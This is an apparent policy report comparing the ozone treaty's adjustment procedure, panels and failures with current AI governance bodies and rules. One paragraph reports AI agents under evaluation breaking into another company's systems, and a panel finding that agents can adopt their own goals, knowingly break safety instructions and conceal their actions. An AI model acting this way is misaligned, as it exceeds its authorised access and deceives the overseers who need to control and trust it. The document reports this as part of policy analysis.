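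The hope of selling substitutes cannot explain the whole change either. According to Andersen and colleagues, other fluorine-based chemicals, the kind DuPont sold, replaced ozone-depleting substances in only about 15% of their former uses. In most of the rest, users switched to a different technology, prevented leaks or did without the product. The companies that used CFCs made many of those decisions, and DuPont's plans do not explain them.

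### How the trade ban worked

A country that stays outside an environmental treaty can enjoy the benefits while others pay for them. It can also attract companies that want to avoid the rules. The Protocol reduced both incentives to stay out by banning trade in the controlled substances with countries outside it and threatening to ban trade in products made with them. According to Dugoua, the economist Scott Barrett argued in 1999 that these trade measures solved the problem of enforcing the treaty. Barrett's earlier models had predicted that countries sign such agreements only when cooperation costs them little.

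The pressure grows as more countries join. Suppose giving up CFCs would cost a country a net $10 million, and staying out would cost it $200,000 for each member it could no longer trade with. With 30 members, staying out would cost $6 million, so the country would stay out, but with 60 it would cost $12 million, so the country would join, which would raise the cost of staying out for everyone else. The figures are invented, but they show why the early membership of most major producers mattered so much. Andersen and colleagues note that many CFC-using factories in developing countries were also exposed to this pressure because they belonged to multinational companies and exported to industrial countries.

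The ban also mattered to companies. DuPont warned that participation had to be as broad as possible, or production would move to countries that had not signed. The ban let a company close its CFC plant with less fear that a competitor abroad would take its customers.

But the ban did not bring in everyone. DeSombre points out that it worked best on countries that needed to import CFCs. China and India could make their own, and if they had stayed out, they could have supplied other outsiders and formed a rival trading bloc. By the London negotiations, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only large developing-country users of CFCs to have joined. According to one forecast at the time, China and India would be using a third of the world's CFCs by 2008.

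### What the Multilateral Fund bought

In London, the Parties created the Multilateral Fund to bring such countries into the treaty. It pays the agreed incremental costs of phasing out the chemicals, which are the extra expenses the treaty causes. If a refrigerator factory has to spend $3 million on new equipment and would have spent $1 million on replacements anyway, the Fund can cover the other $2 million.

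A committee of 14 Parties, half of them developing countries, approves the spending. It decides by the same rule the Parties use for adjustments, so neither donors nor recipients can control the money alone. By early 1999, industrial countries had paid in more than $847 million, and the committee had approved nearly 3,000 projects. The Ozone Secretariat counts US$360 million of the US$695 million refill for 2027 to 2029 as new contributions.

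China and India joined after the London meeting, and DeSombre credits the Fund. The order of events supports this, since the trade ban and the ten-year delay dated from 1987 and had not persuaded them to join. The Fund also gave countries a reason to expand production during the delay, because they could expect it to pay for closing the new plants later. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The committee refused to fund such projects and would not pay to convert or close plants built after August 1995.

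The ban and the Fund explain why countries joined better than they explain why the limits tightened. The faster Copenhagen dates applied only to industrial countries, which received no money from the Fund. Still, wide membership made deep cuts worthwhile, because industrial countries had less reason to close their own factories while China and India remained free to expand. The Parties also agreed to the Fund and the first phase-out at the same meeting, partly as one bargain.

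### What models of a world without the treaty show

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated an atmosphere in which ozone-depleting substances grew by 3% a year, using a model in which chemistry, temperature and winds affected one another. In the simulation, the world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. Severe ozone loss, which is seasonal in the Antarctic hole, became year-round at both poles. In the 2050s ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere also collapsed, because the air there had become cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060 the summer level of the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

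The result depends on the growth rate. At 3% a year, a quantity grows more than fourfold in fifty years. Swanson and Mason estimate a tripling over the same period, which implies growth of only about 2.2% a year. At that rate, the same damage would have come later, and voluntary cuts would have delayed it further.

The simulation shows how much harm the world avoided by not letting the use of these chemicals grow. It reveals almost nothing about the effect of the adjustment procedure, because the atmosphere responds only to the amount of chlorine and bromine in it. If governments had made the same cuts through ordinary amendments, or companies had made them unprompted, the model would show the same benefit. To estimate the procedure's effect, a modeller would have to compare the actual treaty with one that had the same members and substitutes but no quick way to change the limits. Nobody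 can observe that second treaty, so the modeller would have to guess its later limits.

### What could separate the explanations

Most industrial countries phased out the chemicals faster than the treaty required. This fits the industry account, in which companies had found good substitutes and the law followed. It also fits the view that the treaty's design mattered, since companies may have moved early because they expected tighter limits. The companies' investment papers might help distinguish the two explanations by showing whether managers approved new plants because they expected a ban or because the product would sell anyway.

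Comparing countries suggests that the old chemicals stayed attractive wherever the law or a tax did not make them scarce or expensive. If the substitutes had won on price, companies in developing countries should have adopted them too, despite their later deadlines. Instead, DeSombre reports, the major producers among those countries increased their output of the old chemicals during the 1990s, and by 1999 China was making 90% of the world's halons. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because higher output also gave a developing country a higher baseline for its freeze. In industrial countries, smugglers found many buyers for cheap illegal CFCs, mainly to refill car air conditioners.

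Easy adjustment seems to have helped most where industry could find replacements. The Parties could adjust the controls on methyl bromide as easily as those on CFCs, but farmers had fewer good substitutes for it, and governments kept asking for exemptions. The best evidence that the assessment panels contributed to the tightening would be negotiating records showing that a government changed its position after reading a panel's report and before its own companies changed theirs.

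DeSombre doubts that we can learn much about treaties in general from the ozone case, because its circumstances were unusually favourable. The rich countries most worried about the problem had also caused most of it, so they could achieve a great deal by regulating their own industries. The chemicals were man-made and had a limited range of uses. Scientists resolved the main uncertainty within a few years, and some of the companies that made the harmful products could profit from replacing them. A treaty on AI or another subject could have the same review dates and voting rule but none of these advantages.

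## Where has the design failed or been too slow?

Despite those advantages, the Parties have controlled some chemicals late and others not at all. The procedure has worked well on chemicals that the treaty lists, scientists can measure and industry can replace, but poorly on emissions that the original definitions left out. For the Parties to tighten a control, someone has to detect the problem, the panels have to give sound advice, the Parties have to agree to act, and their powers have to cover the source. Each of the five cases below failed to meet at least one of these requirements.

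| Case | What failed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Methyl bromide | Decision | American exemptions lasted until 2016, after a ban in 2005 |
| CFC-11 | Detection | About five years before scientists reported the new emissions |
| Feedstocks | Advice, then reach and decision | Leaks still have no limit |
| HFCs | Reach | Seven years from the first proposals to an amendment |
| HFC-23 | Detection and decision | Reports and measurements have disagreed since about 2015 |

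### Methyl bromide: exemptions from a ban

Farmers inject methyl bromide into soil before planting to kill fungi, weeds and worms, and strawberry and tomato growers relied on it heavily. When the Parties agreed in 1997 that industrial countries would give it up by 2005, they also let governments ask for critical-use exemptions if doing without the pesticide would cause "a significant market disruption" and users had no technically and economically feasible alternative. The test the Parties had adopted in 1992 for exempting CFCs was stricter, because a use had to be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society.

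For 2005, the first year of the methyl bromide ban, the Parties exempted about 16,000 tonnes in industrial countries, more than a quarter of what those countries had used in 1991. The United States received over half. The Parties first allowed it 8,942 tonnes, the amount at issue in *NRDC v. EPA*, and later raised that to 9,553.

| Year | American exemption (tonnes) | Share of 1991 consumption |
|---|---|---|
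| 2005 | 9,553 | 37% |
| 2008 | 5,355 | 21% |
| 2010 | 3,233 | 13% |
| 2012 | 1,023 | 4% |
| 2014 | 442 | 1.7% |
| 2016 | 235 | 0.9% |

The United States stopped requesting exemptions for methyl bromide after 2016, but a few other countries continued to. TEAP's methyl bromide committee was still assessing requests in 2024, according to an Ozone Secretariat list of meeting documents.

The sociologist Brian Gareau argued in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013) that the Parties had treated CFCs as a danger to everyone, but with methyl bromide they used these exemptions to protect the market position of particular growers, above all California's strawberry growers. The "market disruption" test made a grower's losses a valid reason to keep using a banned chemical. It also gave the growers' own figures on costs and yields great weight in the experts' assessments. Gareau links the change to the spread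 of free-market thinking among governments since the 1980s.

Defenders argue that the exemptions kept states inside the treaty. This is plausible for the United States, where Congress had already barred the EPA from going further than the Protocol required. Congress might have overridden a ban without exceptions, and other governments could then have asked why they should comply. No Party left, and the American exemption shrank almost to nothing in eleven years. But the need for some exemption does not explain why the Parties let American users produce or import thousands of tonnes more while the country held a stockpile about as large as the whole exemption.

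The delay with methyl bromide did less lasting harm than a similar delay with CFCs would have done. Methyl bromide stays in the air for less than a year on average, so its concentration falls soon after people use less. The concentration dropped from about 9.2 parts per trillion in the late 1990s to under 7 two decades later, although the oceans and other natural sources also emit the gas.

Exporters and port authorities also fumigate grain, timber and other goods with methyl bromide to kill pests. The Parties have always exempted this larger use from the limits, and it consumes roughly 10,000 tonnes a year. Parties that have ratified the Beijing Amendment of 1999 must report the amounts but do not have to reduce them.

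### CFC-11: hidden production

By 2010 every Party was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. The gas was still escaping from old foam and refrigerators, as everyone expected. Scientists can estimate these emissions without visiting a factory, by measuring the gas in remote places and working out how much the atmosphere holds:

emissions = change in the atmospheric total + amount removed during the year

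The atmosphere held about 5 million tonnes of CFC-11, which has a lifetime of about 50 years, so about 100,000 tonnes broke down each year. If the total fell by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, people must have released about 50,000 tonnes that year.

In May 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had declined steadily from 2002 to 2012 and then only about half as fast. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%. Winds could have caused part of the slowdown, because they affect how quickly the gas reaches the stratosphere, where sunlight destroys it. Old buildings could also have been releasing it faster. They tested these explanations and concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 again. Air samples from Hawaii suggested that the extra emissions came from eastern Asia.

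In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had confirmed using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. It was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In May 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source with measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When the concentration at a station jumps, modellers can use weather records to work out where the air came from. They found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40 to 60% of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions.

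Chinese authorities inspected foam factories, seized CFC-11 and shut down illegal production. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, between 2018 and 2019, returning to their 2008–2012 average. Scientists published that result in February 2021.

About seven years passed between the start of the rise in CFC-11 emissions and their fall, and for more than five of those years nobody had publicly reported a problem. Once scientists did, emissions dropped within about a year. The Parties did not have to negotiate a new rule, since the treaty already set the limit for CFC-11 at zero and foam makers had substitutes. But the treaty relies on governments' own production figures, which do not include factories that hide from those governments. The scientists who found the rise ran a research network that the treaty had not created and did not control.

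The illegal production also left a stock of CFC-11 in new foam, which will leak for decades. Montzka and colleagues estimated this stock at 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes. The range is wide because they could measure how much CFC-11 had escaped but not how much remained in the foam.

### Feedstocks: an assumption nobody had to check

The Parties left feedstocks out of the definition of production partly because industry estimated that only about 0.5% would leak. The estimate seemed reasonable because a company loses money when its raw material escapes. The Parties also expected factories to use less feedstock over time.

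*Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) reports that both expectations were wrong. It puts typical emissions at 3.6% of production. Use of the chemicals as feedstock for plastics, non-stick coatings and the substitutes that replaced older ozone-depleting substances rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. If an official in 2000 had estimated future leaks from that year's volume and the 0.5% rate, emissions in 2024 would have been about 19 times the estimate, because the leak rate was 7.2 times as high and the volume 2.63 times as large. This assumes that the mix of chemicals stayed the same.

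To find out what this means for the ozone layer, Reimann and colleagues projected the feedstock use of each chemical to 2100, starting from production trends between 2014 and 2024. They then ran three cases with the same growth in use but different leak rates. Winn (2026), in *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years*, gives the results:

| Leak rate from 2025 | Recovery to the 1980 level |
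|---|---|
| None | 2065 |
| 0.5% | 2066 |
| 3.6% for most chemicals | 2073 |

The delay compared with the 0.5% case is seven years (range 6 to 11). In all three cases, total emissions fall until about mid-century because old refrigerators and foam release less each year. But with 3.6% leakage, emissions level off around 2045 and have fallen by only half by 2100.

If the assumed leak rate of 0.5% had been right, the exemption would have done little harm, delaying ozone recovery by a single year. The Parties' mistake was to write the exemption into a definition without requiring anyone to test that rate. Governments have had to report how much feedstock they use but not how much leaks. Scientists on the global monitoring network AGAGE noticed the problem only when they found more of these gases in the air than known sources could explain.

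The weakest part of the calculation is the forecast of feedstock use, which extends a ten-year trend through the rest of the century. Susan Solomon, one of the paper's scientists, expects chemical companies to switch to other raw materials. The leak rate can change too. Reimann suggests that companies either replace the chemicals or capture more of what escapes.

The Parties adopted a decision on minimising feedstock emissions in 2024, but they have not followed it with a limit. In Nairobi in November 2025, they could not agree even to request more information, according to IISD's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025). Supporters of the request wanted governments to submit emissions data voluntarily and TEAP to model how the leaks might affect the ozone layer. Some delegations objected to the extra work. One asked what the proposal was for, given that the treaty does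 not count feedstock as production. Others noted that the panels were already studying the subject. The supporters first singled out halon 1301, which factories use to make the insecticide fipronil, and then offered to refer more generally to chemicals with exceptionally high leak rates, but the group rejected both versions.

Reimann and colleagues published their findings five months later, in April 2026. Feedstocks were not among the main topics when delegates met in Bangkok that July, and the Ozone Secretariat listed no decision on them among the main results of the November meeting in Kigali. Even if all the delegates had agreed to limit feedstocks, they would have needed an amendment to do it.

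### HFCs: a harm outside the treaty's purpose

HFCs helped the Parties phase out CFCs and HCFCs quickly, because they contain no chlorine or bromine and work in similar equipment. The experts knew early that HFCs warmed the climate. In 2005, TEAP and the IPCC published a joint report on how to protect both the ozone layer and the climate. In 2009, Guus Velders and colleagues projected that without controls, HFCs could add as much warming as 9 to 19% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions by 2050.

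Limiting HFCs required an amendment, and because HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, it was unclear whether the Montreal Protocol should cover them. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed an amendment in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico soon proposed their own. India, China and several Gulf states objected that HFCs belonged under the climate treaty, which already covered them. They also worried about the cost of substitutes and how well air conditioners using them would work in the hottest countries.

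The Kigali Amendment settled the dispute in 2016 by giving different groups different schedules:

| Group | First limit | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| Most industrial countries | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% cut in 2036 |
| Most developing countries | Freeze in 2024 | 80% cut in 2045 |
| Ten countries, including India and Saudi Arabia | Freeze in 2028 | 85% cut in 2047 |

For most developing countries, the first limit on HFCs came fifteen years after the first proposals. Companies spent much of that time installing equipment that uses HFCs and will need refilling for years. Even so, the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) reports that the 2022 scientific assessment estimated the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The Ozone Secretariat's higher figure, up to 1°C, includes the effect of more efficient cooling equipment.

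The rise of HFCs was a side effect of the ozone treaty's success, but phasing out CFCs, which are also powerful greenhouse gases, prevented far more warming than HFCs caused. A stricter regime might have refused any substitute known to warm the climate. In the early 1990s that could have kept CFCs in use longer, so the Parties' decision to allow HFCs was defensible at the time. However, they had no quick way to limit HFCs later.

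Nitrous oxide depletes ozone, but the treaty does not list it. Much of what people emit comes from fertilised fields and manure. In July 2026 Lesotho asked for the panels to study it, calling it the last uncontrolled ozone-depleting substance. Lesotho withdrew the proposal that week but said it might raise the matter again, according to IISD's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026). The Parties would need another amendment to limit nitrous oxide, and farms are much harder to count than chemical factories.

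### HFC-23: a by-product with two sets of figures

Factories that make HCFC-22 also produce some HFC-23, a greenhouse gas with little commercial use. The Parties are phasing out HCFC-22 as a refrigerant, but factories still make large quantities of it as feedstock for plastics such as Teflon. Since 2020, the Kigali Amendment has required Parties to destroy the HFC-23 from these factories "to the extent practicable".

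Emissions of HFC-23 have stayed high, although governments' reports imply that little of the gas should now escape. Estimates based on measurements of the air put emissions at a record 17,300 tonnes in 2019 and 14,000 tonnes in 2023, according to *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024). The 2023 figure was five times what governments had reported for 2021. Kieran Stanley and colleagues had found a similar mismatch in 2020. Emissions reached a then-record high in 2018, even though reports from China and India implied that they should have fallen steeply.

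TEAP estimates HFC-23 emissions by adding up what factories are thought to generate and destroy, while the Scientific Assessment Panel works backwards from concentrations in the atmosphere. In 2025 their totals differed by 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes a year. The Protocol counts a tonne of HFC-23 as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the missing emissions are equivalent to 142 to 197 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. At that year's meeting, some delegates stressed that the gap exceeded the uncertainties both panels acknowledged, and TEAP had found no new industry that could account for it.

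At the 2025 meeting, one delegation wanted the panels to give more detail about a discrepancy in eastern China that began around 2015. Around the same time, the market ended for credits that had paid factories to destroy HFC-23 under a UN climate programme. A factory that loses such payments has less reason to run its incinerator, but TEAP stressed that any link to the discrepancy would be speculative.

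IISD reports that delegates argued at length over whether to name a region, then removed the reference. They asked both panels for another update and invited governments to submit information voluntarily. Some delegates already doubted the value of ordering the same study again. When the panels presented their update in November 2026, the gap was still there. The Parties encouraged governments to share measurements and asked the Scientific Assessment Panel for further analysis.

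CFC-11 was easier to deal with because any new production broke the rules, and a government could close an illegal factory without giving up a legal industry. HCFC-22 factories are legal when they make feedstock, and they must destroy their HFC-23 by-product only as far as "practicable", so Parties can dispute how much that requires. An outsider therefore needs evidence about particular plants to show that a Party has broken its promise.

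The Parties have not agreed on what to do when atmospheric measurements don't match governments' reports. They can be firm when a breach is established. In November 2025 they suspended trade in HCFCs with North Korea, the first time they had used that penalty.

### Too few stations to find the source

A remote station can show that world emissions have risen. To find the country responsible, scientists need stations close enough to catch pollution before it mixes into the surrounding air. The Gosan and Hateruma stations happened to be downwind of the CFC-11 factories in eastern China. Much of Africa, South America and southern Asia has no such stations, so a factory there could release a banned gas for years before anyone traced it. This may be why scientists never located the source of a large part of the CFC-11 rise.

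An advisory committee has identified ten locations for possible new stations. In November 2025 the Parties set aside $100,000 to keep evaluating sites and prepare for the next steps, but this does not pay for building or running a station. They also asked the Multilateral Fund to consider supporting pilot projects.

In Kigali a year later, the Parties discussed new stations in underrepresented regions, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on how the stations would operate in host countries. They discussed who would govern and pay for the stations, who could use the data and who would be liable, but the meeting ended without a decision, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Governments have a reason to be wary of hosting a station, since its measurements could show that their own factories are breaking the rules. The Parties also postponed a decision on better licensing and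 data reporting to fight illegal trade.

Meanwhile, the existing monitoring network is shrinking. WMO has warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Observing the ozone hole can't replace this network, because the hole varies too much from year to year to show the effect of a few thousand tonnes of illegal CFCs. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), and the 2026 hole was the largest in about a decade, mostly because of the weather.

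### How far the recovery date has moved

Scientists give two kinds of recovery date, and news reports often mix them up. One is the year in which the chlorine and bromine available to destroy ozone should return to their 1980 level. The other is the year in which ozone itself should return to its 1980 level. Away from the poles, ozone can reach its 1980 level before chlorine and bromine do, because greenhouse gases cool the upper stratosphere and slow the reactions that destroy ozone.

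| Assessment | Chlorine and bromine, middle latitudes | Ozone over Antarctica |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | about 2044 | about 2050 |
| 2006 | 2049 | about 2065 |
| 2022 | 2066 | about 2066 |

WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) notes that the 2022 assessment also projected ozone recovery by about 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 over the rest of the world. Reimann and colleagues' reference date of 2066 for the middle latitudes therefore appears to refer to chlorine and bromine, not ozone.

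Not all of the delay reflects a failure of the treaty. In 2006 scientists pushed back the Antarctic date largely because they had found that air over the pole had been in the stratosphere longer than they had assumed, giving CFCs more time to break down. They pushed back the middle-latitude date mainly because they expected larger emissions, including from old equipment.

Megan Lickley and colleagues examined why projected ozone recovery slipped a further 17 years between the 2006 and 2022 assessments. According to the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*, part of the delay came from better estimates of how long the gases last and how much ozone they destroy, and the rest came from higher emissions than scientists had expected. Undocumented production of CFC-11 and carbon tetrachloride contributed to those emissions, but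 Lickley says cheating played only a minor role. Leaks of lawfully produced chemicals mattered more, both from factories that use them as feedstock and from old refrigerators and foam.

NOAA scientists said in November 2026 that the ozone layer was still on track to recover later this century. Collecting and destroying the chemicals in old equipment in time would keep them out of the air. No adjustment can require this, because the treaty limits production and trade, and companies made these chemicals long ago. In 2025 the Parties asked the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel to estimate how much used and unwanted refrigerant exists worldwide and to identify which plants could reclaim or destroy it. The report is due at their 2027 meeting, forty years after they began counting production.

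## Which parts of this design do AI rules already have?

Lawmakers and diplomats have built AI versions of most parts of the ozone treaty's design, but in different places. Scientific panels on AI report to the world's governments but have no binding limits to report on. The European Union can change a threshold for AI models without passing a new law, though the change applies only in its own market. California reviews its definitions every year, but its legislature must pass any changes. No AI regime has a real equivalent of TEAP, the panel that tells the Parties to the ozone treaty which chemicals industry can stop using and by when.

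### Two panels with no limits to adjust

The older of the two international panels writes the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the panel. Experts from 33 countries contributed to the first full edition of January 2025, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), which reviews treaty proposals and makes one of its own. The second edition followed in February 2026.

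Bengio's team soon concluded that a yearly report could not keep up with the field. In October and November 2025 it published two shorter "key updates", the first on new capabilities and their risks, the second on technical safeguards. TEAP's yearly reports serve a similar purpose between the ozone assessments, which come out every four years.

The second body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) provides for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus thematic briefs when the panel sees a need. The panel reviews existing research and does not commission its own. It also updates governments on its work up to twice a year, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

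The General Assembly adopted that resolution without a vote in August 2025, but the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel's 40 members in February 2026. The appointments passed 117 to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, Newsday reported. The UN Secretary-General had picked the members from more than 2,600 candidates, and they serve for three years. An American diplomat complained that the selection was not transparent and told the Assembly that the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies", according to the Inquirer. The panel has no authority over AI, since it can only write reports. If the United States objects even to that, it would presumably put up much more resistance to a body that could change binding limits.

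The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings within five months. Its *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, just before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN conference in Geneva. The report's central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also said that policymakers need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late, a difficulty the ozone negotiators would have recognised. The next yearly report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

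In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI showed that it could respond to events by issuing a brief on an incident from that summer. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the brief, which it summarised in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

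The UN's AI panel closely resembles the ozone panels in some ways. Its members serve in a personal capacity, it must not prescribe policy, and the UN does not review or approve its findings, so governments cannot soften them as they can the IPCC's summaries. One difference is that it is not allowed to cover military AI.

The bigger difference is that the ozone panels report to a meeting that can change binding limits, while the AI panel reports to the Global Dialogue, which has no limits to assess and cannot bind anyone. The first legally binding international treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2024, would also give the panel little to assess. It sets out broad duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but no numerical limits that its members could tighten.

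### Is there a counterpart to TEAP?

AI proposals that draw on the ozone treaty tend to copy its scientific panel. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI to build expert agreement about risks and opportunities. The possible models for the commission were the IPCC, a similar body for biodiversity, and the ozone treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel. The paper also recommended that the commission be relevant to policy without prescribing it, which is how the UN later described the reports of its own AI panel.

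While a science panel can tell governments that a danger is growing, TEAP tells them what industry can do about it. An AI equivalent might assess how soon every frontier developer could protect its models from theft by a well-funded criminal group, and what that would cost. Governments could then set a deadline with some confidence that companies could meet it.

Several bodies do part of this work:

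- The EU has a scientific panel of up to 60 experts who advise on the most capable models. But the law requires them to be independent of AI providers, which rules out the kind of company engineers on whom TEAP relies.
- Government AI safety institutes test models before and after release. They have technical staff, and the British and American institutes have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI together. But they mostly examine one model at a time, and they depend heavily on what access companies agree to give.
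- International standards bodies bring together engineers from rival companies, as TEAP does. However, their task is to agree on the wording of a standard, and they do not report to governments on how far a limit could be tightened.

The standards bodies are also slow. Ho and colleagues warned in 2023 that international standard-setting might not keep up with AI, and suggested working with expert bodies that could move faster. Scholefield and colleagues report that Kristina Fort proposed that the safety institutes write standards themselves. Fort expected the institutes to be quicker than the international bodies, although people might see their standards as less legitimate.

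These pieces could be combined into a closer copy of TEAP, for example by letting a safety institute convene working groups of company engineers on security, testing and monitoring. But TEAP's reports matter because the Parties ask for them and then have to make a decision, and AI rules have no body that does this.

### How the EU can change its threshold

AI law's closest equivalent to an adjustment is in the EU's AI Act of 2024. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can try to show that its model does not pose systemic risk.

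The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the number by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not go through the full lawmaking process. It works as follows:

1. The Commission consults experts whom the member states have named.
2. It adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit.
3. Either of them has three months to object, and can extend that by another three.
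4. If neither objects, the new threshold enters into force for companies across the EU.

The Parliament can block the change with a majority of all its members, and the Council can block it with a qualified majority, meaning a large share of governments that together represent most of the EU's population. No single government can veto the new number or opt out of it, and no national parliament has to ratify it.

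Delegated acts are easier to use than the Montreal procedure, because an adjustment needs broad support, whereas a delegated act goes through unless a majority blocks it. The Parliament and the Council still keep some control over the Commission. Its power to adopt these acts runs for five years at a time from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either institution objects, and either can revoke it at any time.

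Each Party's CFC limit capped how much it could consume, whereas the EU threshold only determines which models carry extra duties. A company may still train a model as large as it wants. Lowering the threshold would extend those duties to more models without making the duties stricter for models already covered.

The Commission can also use this power to loosen the rules. The act tells it to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But as companies train larger models, 10²⁵ FLOP also covers more models that are no longer among the most capable, and the Commission would raise the threshold if it wanted to cover only those that are. The ozone treaty also allows changes in both directions, but it at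 least names the elimination of ozone-depleting substances as its goal.

The EU's scientific panel has one power that the ozone panels lack. It can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model below the threshold is as capable as those above it. The Commission can then choose to demand information, test the model or add it to the systemic-risk category. A model can therefore come under the stricter rules before anyone changes the general threshold, which helps if compute turns out to be a poor guide to danger.

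The act also requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The Commission must evaluate the whole act by August 2029 and every four years after that, the same interval as the ozone assessments.

### Yearly reviews in California and New York

Other governments have tried to give officials a similar power. In March 2025 Scholefield and colleagues listed three precedents for revising a compute threshold: the EU's act, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and California's bill SB 1047. Only the EU's act was in force by then, because California's governor had vetoed the bill in September 2024 and President Trump had revoked the order in January 2025.

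| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | How it can change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Commission decides, unless the Parliament or Council objects | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ | Secretary of Commerce decides | Revoked |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ at first | State agency decides | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Legislature decides, after yearly advice | In force |
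| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Threshold set by statute | Applies from January 2027 |

SB 53, which California adopted in September 2025, kept the duty to review definitions but dropped the quick way to change them. It requires developers of frontier models to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and it places more duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Every year, the state's Department of Technology must assess whether the definitions of a frontier model and its developers still fit the technology and send recommendations to the legislature, with the first due by 1 January 2027. If the department recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would not change until both houses passed a bill and the governor signed it.

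A yearly report still puts the question on the legislature's agenda, which is part of what the ozone treaty's review dates did. But the Parties in London knew they could settle the matter at their meeting, while California's legislators can leave the report unread.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows the Californian law, including its threshold. It gives developers 72 hours to report incidents instead of 15 days, and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them and publish a report each year. In principle, each state can copy the other's improvements, as California and New York did here, but neither can bind the other or another country.

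### Which way have the rules moved?

No government is known to have tightened a compute threshold already in force. The EU has apparently never used its power to change the 10²⁵ figure. Governments have made AI rules stricter mainly by passing new laws, while many of their changes to existing rules and bills have loosened the requirements.

The clearest case is the EU's "digital omnibus", a package of changes to its digital laws that the Commission proposed in November 2025. It covered the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, which were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to delay most of these rules until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. Besides loosening these rules, they agreed to tighten others by banning AI tools that make sexual images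 of people without their consent.

One of the Commission's main reasons for the delay was that Europe's standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed to comply. Nearly the opposite happened with CFCs, where experts' findings helped governments bring the phase-out dates forward. The comparison is limited, because the delay did not affect the duties on models with systemic risk, which began to apply in August 2025.

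New York loosened its law before it took effect. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the bill that December only after agreeing with legislators to remove the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

Developers also have their own rules, usually called safety frameworks. A typical framework sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to substantially help someone build a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the company will apply once a model reaches them. Because the company wrote the framework, it can change it quickly.

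AI companies can revise their own safety rules, and they have both loosened and tightened them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate.

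SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their frameworks and follow them. If they make an important change, they must publish the new version within 30 days and give their reasons. This makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly, but the law still leaves the content largely to the company, whereas a Party to the ozone treaty cannot raise its own CFC limit unilaterally.

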